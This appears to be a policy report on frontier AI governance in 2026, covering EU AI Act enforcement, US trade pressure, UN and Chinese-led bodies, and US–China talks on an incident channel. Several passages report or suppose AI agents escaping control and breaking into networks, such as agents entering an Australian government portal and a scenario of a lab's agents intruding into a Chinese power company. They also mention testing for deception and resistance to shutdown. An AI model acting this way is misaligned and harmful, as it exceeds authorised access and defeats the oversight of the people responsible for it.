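No Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, was on the September list, although the AI Office had included Chinese companies in its August requests for information. Their absence leaves the Commission without an agreed standard for assessing the companies it knows least about, though it does not prove that they break the Act.

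The Brussels effect is also weaker for them. It depends on *P*, the profit that a company would lose by leaving Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it would lose some profit. A developer that mainly publishes weights for anyone to download may earn very little from Europeans, so the threat of losing the market would give it little reason to comply, even though its model could be on thousands of European computers.

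### Delayed and withheld launches

If a company responds to a European rule by keeping a product out of Europe, the rule changes only what Europeans can buy. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26% of its releases.

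The dataset contains 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets, and the report tentatively attributes 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The UK has similar data protection law but fewer delays, which the report attributes to tougher enforcement and slower guidance in the EU on how the rules apply to language models.

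These delays seldom kept Europeans from the best model. EU users once waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model ranked first, but European developers could build on it from the start. From January to May 2026, companies did not delay any public release in either market. The American order that suspended Fable and Mythos in June cut Europeans off from frontier models more than any European rule did in those months.

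The data stop before the Commission could enforce the frontier duties. Several products were missing from Europe that autumn, including Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, told the programme that strict European technology laws caused such delays.

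Those laws include rules on data protection and on opening products to competitors, so it is hard to tell how much the AI Act contributed. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* says that Apple has not fully explained why the new Siri is unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU. An analyst it interviewed blames a clash between Apple's closed systems and European demands. Apple also held the new Siri back in China, saying it was working through regulatory requirements there. A company can withhold assistants like these, which have access to a user's messages and apps, while still selling Europeans the underlying model.

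### American pressure since February 2025

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance criticised European digital rules as a burden on American companies. Later that month Trump ordered the US Trade Representative to scrutinise the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, along with national taxes on digital services. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat smaller competitors, and the Digital Services Act requires them to deal with illegal content. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg. This was the most direct American attack on the frontier rules, but the Commission published the Code anyway.

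Trade then gave Washington more leverage. In July 2025 the United States and the EU made a deal at Turnberry, Scotland. The United States capped most tariffs on European goods at 15%, and the EU promised to cut its own. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later hinted that lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium, then at 50%, would depend on the EU loosening its digital rules, according to Mondaq.

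In December the US trade office threatened to retaliate if the EU kept restricting American service companies. Sacks explained the reasoning a month later, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). He called the Digital Services Act a "digital speed trap" for fining American companies and said it was effectively a tariff, which the United States could answer with its own tariffs.

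His comparison of fines to tariffs has some merit, since most of the companies large enough to fall under the strictest European rules are American. But a fine, unlike a tariff, depends on what a company did rather than where its product comes from. The AI Act's compute threshold applies to the French company Mistral as much as to OpenAI.

The EU approved its side of the tariff cuts in June 2026. A Commission spokesman said its laws and freedom to regulate were "not up for negotiation", according to Mint's *The EU Is Cutting Tariffs on the U.S*. Within days, in a Friday social media post, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The following Monday, Commission officials began talks in Washington about whether to hold a regular technology dialogue. The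 Armenian news site mitk.am reports that AI was on the agenda and that the State Department called for deregulation and cooperation on AI and chips.

In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares writes. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that he then announced an investigation of European trade practices. The legal basis is Section 301 of US trade law, which lets the government impose tariffs on countries it finds have traded unfairly. The investigation had apparently not started by 28 November, when the Townhall opinion column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged him to open it.

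Another Section 301 case, over excess factory capacity rather than digital rules, has gone further. On 25 November the trade office proposed a tariff of up to 15% on European goods, or a rate of 20% if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory (*Tariff-ied!*, The National Law Review). The Commission rejected the accusation and said it expected Washington to respect the 15% ceiling agreed at Turnberry (Frankl 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*).

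Washington could still use the alternative rate as a threat over technology. Five extra percentage points on €100 billion of European exports would come to €5 billion, more than five times the Google fine. Hearings start on 25 January 2027, and the Commission reportedly plans to open its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. European officials would therefore be deciding about two American AI companies while Washington decides about European cars and machinery.

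### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws, including the AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the AI part in May 2026. The agreement mainly postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

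The EU did not postpone the duties on frontier models or the Commission's power to enforce them, so reports that Europe has "paused the AI Act" are wrong about the rules that matter most to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Many people saw the delay as a concession to Trump, which fits its timing better than its contents. In July 2025 the Commission ruled out any pause, and four months later, after the Turnberry deal, it proposed one. But it delayed the high-risk rules, which cover European banks, hospitals and manufacturers as well as American suppliers. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have made more sense to postpone the frontier duties, which fall mostly on American companies. The final package also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in January over such images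 made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

Missing technical standards explain much better which duties were postponed. A company that sells a hiring system needs to know how to test it for bias and what records to keep, and the standards that were supposed to cover this were late. CEPA, an American policy institute, reported that the core standards were still drafts and that several countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point, which was due the previous August, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's original proposal also tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as final deadlines. Frontier developers had the Code of Practice to work from,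 so missing standards could not justify postponing their duties.

Much of the political support for a pause came from European worries about competitiveness. The 44 chief executives who asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, from companies such as Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas, feared falling behind the United States and China (SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025)). Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, was the first EU leader to ask for a pause, calling the rules "confusing" without common standards. Spain's digital minister wanted to simplify the rules without abandoning them entirely.

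The missing standards were probably the main reason for this delay, and complaints from European companies made it politically possible. American pressure may have helped, but the delay can be explained without it. American pressure could matter more in enforcement, where officials can wait or settle for a promise without a vote.

### What a contested decision would show

The Commission has already acted against American technology companies under other laws. Besides the Google fine, it fined X about $140 million in 2025 over transparency and its blue check marks, after which Musk said the EU should be abolished. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI chatbots without charge until the Commission finished an investigation, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). These decisions suggest that American threats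 do not stop the Commission from acting. They are weaker evidence that it can judge the safety of a frontier model, which is technically harder than determining whether a chatbot has access to WhatsApp.

By early December 2026 it had not publicly fined a developer or ordered changes to a model under the frontier rules. The real test would be a decision that a foreign developer strongly opposes, such as an order to take a profitable model off the market until it has better safeguards. The company's response would be as informative as the order:

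| Response | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model for all its users | European rules bind the developer and spread abroad |
| It changes the service only in Europe | The rules bind, but there is no Brussels effect |
| It withdraws from Europe | The EU can keep a model off its market but cannot make the developer change it |
| It challenges the order and wins in court | The Commission's powers are narrower than it thought |
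| It refuses, and the Commission backs down | The duties are close to voluntary for a company with a powerful government behind it |

A fine would reveal less about whether European rules bind developers, because a company can pay it without changing what it does. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most useful result would be a ruling on the summer's incidents. Such a ruling could also settle the dispute over unreleased models.

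The rules would be harder to enforce against a Chinese developer of open-weight models. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company could remove it from its own servers within a day, but downloaded copies would remain. Officials would have to turn to the European companies that host those copies or build products on them.

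## Who should make international rules: global bodies, two powers or a group of allies?

Published weights and escaped agents cross borders, so no government can deal with frontier AI on its own. But the United States, China and the EU disagree about who should make the common rules.

China wants international rules to be made by bodies open to every country, mainly the United Nations. The Trump administration will negotiate with China directly but rejects rules made by international organisations. The EU supports the UN's work, and von der Leyen also wants to cooperate with a smaller group of willing partners, starting with Canada and the United Kingdom.

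### The case for each kind of cooperation

Frontier models can harm people in countries that build none. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into an Australian government data portal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Another argument for universal rules is practical, since a developer can publish a model from any country that stays outside a narrower agreement. But nearly 200 governments seldom agree quickly, and they tend to settle on vague wording that requires little of anyone.

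Direct talks between the United States and China avoid much of this. Nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries, and their officials can tell each other things they would never say at a conference, such as which power grid has an unrepaired flaw. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a more self-interested reason in May 2026. He doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, and said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Other countries would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

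China takes part in these talks but does not consider them enough. In September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether a dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI. He replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

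Allied democracies can trust one another more easily because independent courts and a free press make their claims easier to check, and their testing institutes already work together. The EU, the United Kingdom and Canada have about 560 million consumers between them, so a developer would find it hard to ignore a safety test that all three required. They could also start without waiting for Trump or Xi. But none of the three has its own frontier AI company (Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned), so they could not slow frontier development by restraining their own firms.

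Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, seems to want something broader. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks, Daily Sabah reported. He may see a group of allies as a first step towards global rules rather than a replacement for them.

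### Paris, New York and New Delhi

In February 2025, France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries, including China, India and Canada, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as did the EU. The United States refused, and so did the United Kingdom, one of von der Leyen's two chosen partners. They had different reasons. Vance had objected to excessive regulation, whereas the British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

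That July, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan calls for work through the UN on safety, technical standards and help for developing countries. Other countries did not sign it, so it is evidence only of what China wants.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can inspect a laboratory or punish a company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not government representatives. They review research on the risks and benefits of AI and publish an annual report that does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

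Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council a month later that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The following February the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Kratsios's objection would be stronger against a regulator than against a panel that summarises research. He could best reply that scientific panels influence later rules. The UN's climate panel cannot limit anyone's emissions, but governments have built treaties on its findings. If the AI panel concluded that loss of control was a serious danger, the United States would find it harder to treat it as a hoax.

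India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in the same month as the vote. This time both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, along with the EU, the United Kingdom and more than 80 other countries and organisations. Kratsios said at the summit that his government still totally rejected global governance of AI. Neither this declaration nor the Paris statement imposed any duties, so the American change of position probably had more to do with the text's emphasis. The New Delhi declaration was largely about spreading the economic benefits of AI, which suits American companies that sell AI products.

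The summit declarations have gained signatures as they have focused less on the dangers of frontier models. Bletchley had 29 participants and a text about catastrophic harm. New Delhi had three times as many, and its text was mostly about access and growth.

### China's new organisation

Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization at the APEC summit in South Korea in November 2025. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", Dawn reported. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and 10 of the 29 were African and 12 were Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

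By 12 August there were 38 founding states, none of them in the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies. Anna Sytnik, a Russian policy expert, examines the agreement's text in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Any state may join, and each member has one vote in the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. If all 38 states voted, 26 could pass a decision and 13 could block one, so the other members could in principle outvote China.

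Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence. The only permanent bodies are the council and a secretariat. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the agreement doesn't require the council's chair or the secretariat's staff to rotate among regions. The organisation may accept money from states, companies and individuals, but the agreement doesn't cap any one donor's share or require a public register of donations. Funding the secretariat and writing its papers may therefore bring more influence than voting.

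Whether the organisation exists yet depends on the definition, but it is already a working political body with members and meetings. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* quotes Guo as saying that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The Russian government has also accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. Members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

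Its legal status is less clear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but also as the date of the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the two dates may have been mixed up. Sytnik wrote that many signatories had not yet completed ratification.

Some governments want ties with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain, in June and became a founder of China's organisation a month later. Singapore, another member of Pax Silica, is still considering China's invitation, and Bangladesh chose to be an observer. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. The Trump administration evidently doesn't object to groups of allies, since it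 uses one to secure chips and minerals, but it has not offered one for safety rules.

The strongest argument for the Chinese organisation is its planned help with development. As Sytnik points out, the UN gives 193 states a place to discuss principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. China's organisation plans to offer training, run joint projects and help match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation doesn't need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. That seems right, because a government that trains its engineers and builds its public services on Chinese systems will probably find Chinese technical standards convenient too.

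It is much less suited to controlling frontier models. It has no permanent body of independent experts and no binding way to settle disputes, and the home country of most frontier developers is not a member. The agreement also covers only civilian uses of AI, so the organisation has no mandate to address military use, although an Iranian official at the Beijing summit urged countries to take the issue seriously.

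### Trump and Xi's talks from May to September 2026

In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation on AI followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Guo said after the visit that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent described a narrower "protocol", meant mainly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments can easily support that because it restrains neither of them. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two official accounts of the whole visit and finds that Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine. She calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

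The first AI dialogue took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks between the United States and China, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it (United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that the two sides discuss subjects such as chip exports in separate meetings, to improve the atmosphere, but they did nearly the opposite. One benefit of the arrangement is that senior people with direct access to both presidents attend. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the safety talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

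Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. But at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Their governments' written accounts nevertheless match closely. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", a further exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, lists the same three points in almost the same words.

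The only significant difference between the two governments' accounts is in vocabulary. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The difference has no practical effect, but it shows that one government's account of a meeting doesn't prove what the other accepted.

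### Shenzhen

Speaking to APEC leaders in Shenzhen on the morning of 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

News reports differ on the words that followed. Daily Sabah quotes Trump as opposing anything "to control and stifle" the technology, while Anews has "to control or stifle". If he said "or", he rejected any control, but "and" would limit his objection to controls that also hold the technology back, which is easier to reconcile with what he said later that day.

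After meeting Xi, Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

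This was a noticeable change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI as it was. It is still consistent with his dislike of "globalist" rules if he objects mainly to who makes them, because a promise between two presidents creates no institution and either of them can withdraw.

A few days later Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Any" cannot be meant literally, because some missile defences already fire automatically when there is no time for a person to decide. The two governments would have to say which operations count as major. They would also have to define what a human must do, because someone who approves a machine's target list in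 four seconds is involved but would prevent few mistakes.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supports the understanding on human control because, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. But no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Both governments had also declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI that 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed in February 2026.

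In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The White House had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times.

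| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol", mainly to keep models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel; leaders agree to say "super intelligence" | Dialogue and incident channel; China "respects" the American term |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails; humans involved in military decisions | More communication on safety risks; AI under human control |

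September's written agreement is the firmest of these results, since both governments published it. The evidence for the guardrails and the military understanding is what Trump and Bessent told journalists. Xi's remarks are compatible with both but don't confirm either.

### Does the incident channel work?

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November. By early December there was no public sign that it had taken place, so the September session remains the only confirmed one.

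Neither government had announced that the incident channel was working. As of 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel would be most useful after an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face if the victim were on the other side of the Pacific. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which cites LaRoche, the investor Stephen Wu says the agreement should specify whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who answers at each end.

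Suppose that agents from an American laboratory got into the network of a Chinese power company. For a warning to help, several things would have to happen within hours:

1. The laboratory notices that its agents have escaped and works out where they went.
2. It tells the American government.
3. An official decides that the case is serious enough and sends an alert with enough technical detail, such as the addresses the agents used, for Chinese engineers to recognise the intrusion.
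4. A Chinese official with authority over cyber defence receives the alert and believes it.
5. Both sides keep exchanging information until the agents have stopped.

Diplomats cannot fix the weakness in the second step, because governments can share through an incident channel only what companies tell them. The laboratory would have no federal duty to report the attack, so American officials might learn of it from the Chinese. China has promised to impose such a duty on its own developers but has not yet done so.

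The fourth step depends on habit as much as on equipment. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart even though a line between them existed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore emphasises getting Washington and Beijing used to talking before they need to. Routine test messages and exercises would cost little and would show whether the other side answers.

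A government could also abuse the channel by launching a deliberate attack and calling it an accident. The recipient would be wise to check any alert, and evidence such as the laboratory's own logs would make the alert more credible.

### Why notice was easier to agree than limits

The United States and China can warn each other about accidents without weakening their own positions. A limit on development, however, would affect the race between them. Washington had also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so Chinese officials had little reason to expect an equal bargain.

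A broken promise to give warning is also easier for the other side to detect than a broken promise to limit training. If American agents damage a Chinese power company and no warning comes, China will eventually find out because the victim is Chinese. But if an American laboratory secretly trains a model beyond an agreed limit, China might never find out.

An incident channel also needs less domestic political support. Trump and Xi can set one up on their own authority, and no company has to change its plans. A binding limit would need either a law or pressure on companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. But he considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

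Nuclear history offers a little encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, agreed in September 1971 to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in May 1972. Rivals can therefore agree to notify each other before they agree to limits. But the 1972 limits were possible because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and improvements to an algorithm cannot be counted that way.

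### What each track can deliver

| Track | Members | Notice of incidents | Common standards | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No channel | A shared assessment of the evidence | No power to inspect |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states, none from the G7 or EU | No known channel | Technical standards and training for members | No independent experts or binding arbitration |
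| US–China talks | Two governments | Agreed, but not known to be working | Possible exchange of testing methods | None agreed |
| EU, Canada and United Kingdom | Three willing partners, no formal agreement yet | Could share what companies report to each | Good prospects for common tests | Tests of models on their own markets |

None of the four can currently verify a limit on AI development. The usual model for verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can visit nuclear sites around the world because governments have signed agreements to let them in, and can check uranium by weighing and sampling it. A UN agency for AI would need the same consent from the United States and China, so even a universal body would depend on agreement between the two governments.

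The two governments could start smaller, with Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods. Each would run the same tests on its own companies' models and share the results without revealing any weights. But a good test for hacking ability is itself sensitive, because it shows what the tester knows about breaking into networks. Tests for whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down would reveal much less, and both governments say they want to keep AI under human control.

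China would gain more than the United States from an exchange of test results. American officials can already download the leading Chinese open-weight models and test them thoroughly, but Chinese officials cannot do the same with the best American models, which are mostly closed. The United States would therefore have less reason to offer an exchange unless it got something else in return, such as information about unreleased Chinese models.

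Setting common standards is the most promising task for the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom. They can agree on how to test whether an agent can escape from a sandbox without settling who leads the world in AI. They also have a legal base to build on, because all three have signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, though it is not specifically about frontier models. The United Kingdom has one of the most experienced testing institutes, and the EU has the legal power to demand documents and access. If the EU and Canada accepted British evaluations as evidence, a developer would face one demanding test instead of three different ones, and the European AI Office would need fewer experts of its own.

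The three governments could also share incident reports. A warning about a flaw in a widely used model would help defenders in all three places. The companies would want assurances of confidentiality, and the governments would first have to agree on which incidents to report.

American participation would make such a group far stronger, and some cooperation already takes place below the presidential level. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, ten months after Kratsios had rejected international control of AI. Such joint testing gives neither government authority over the other's companies.
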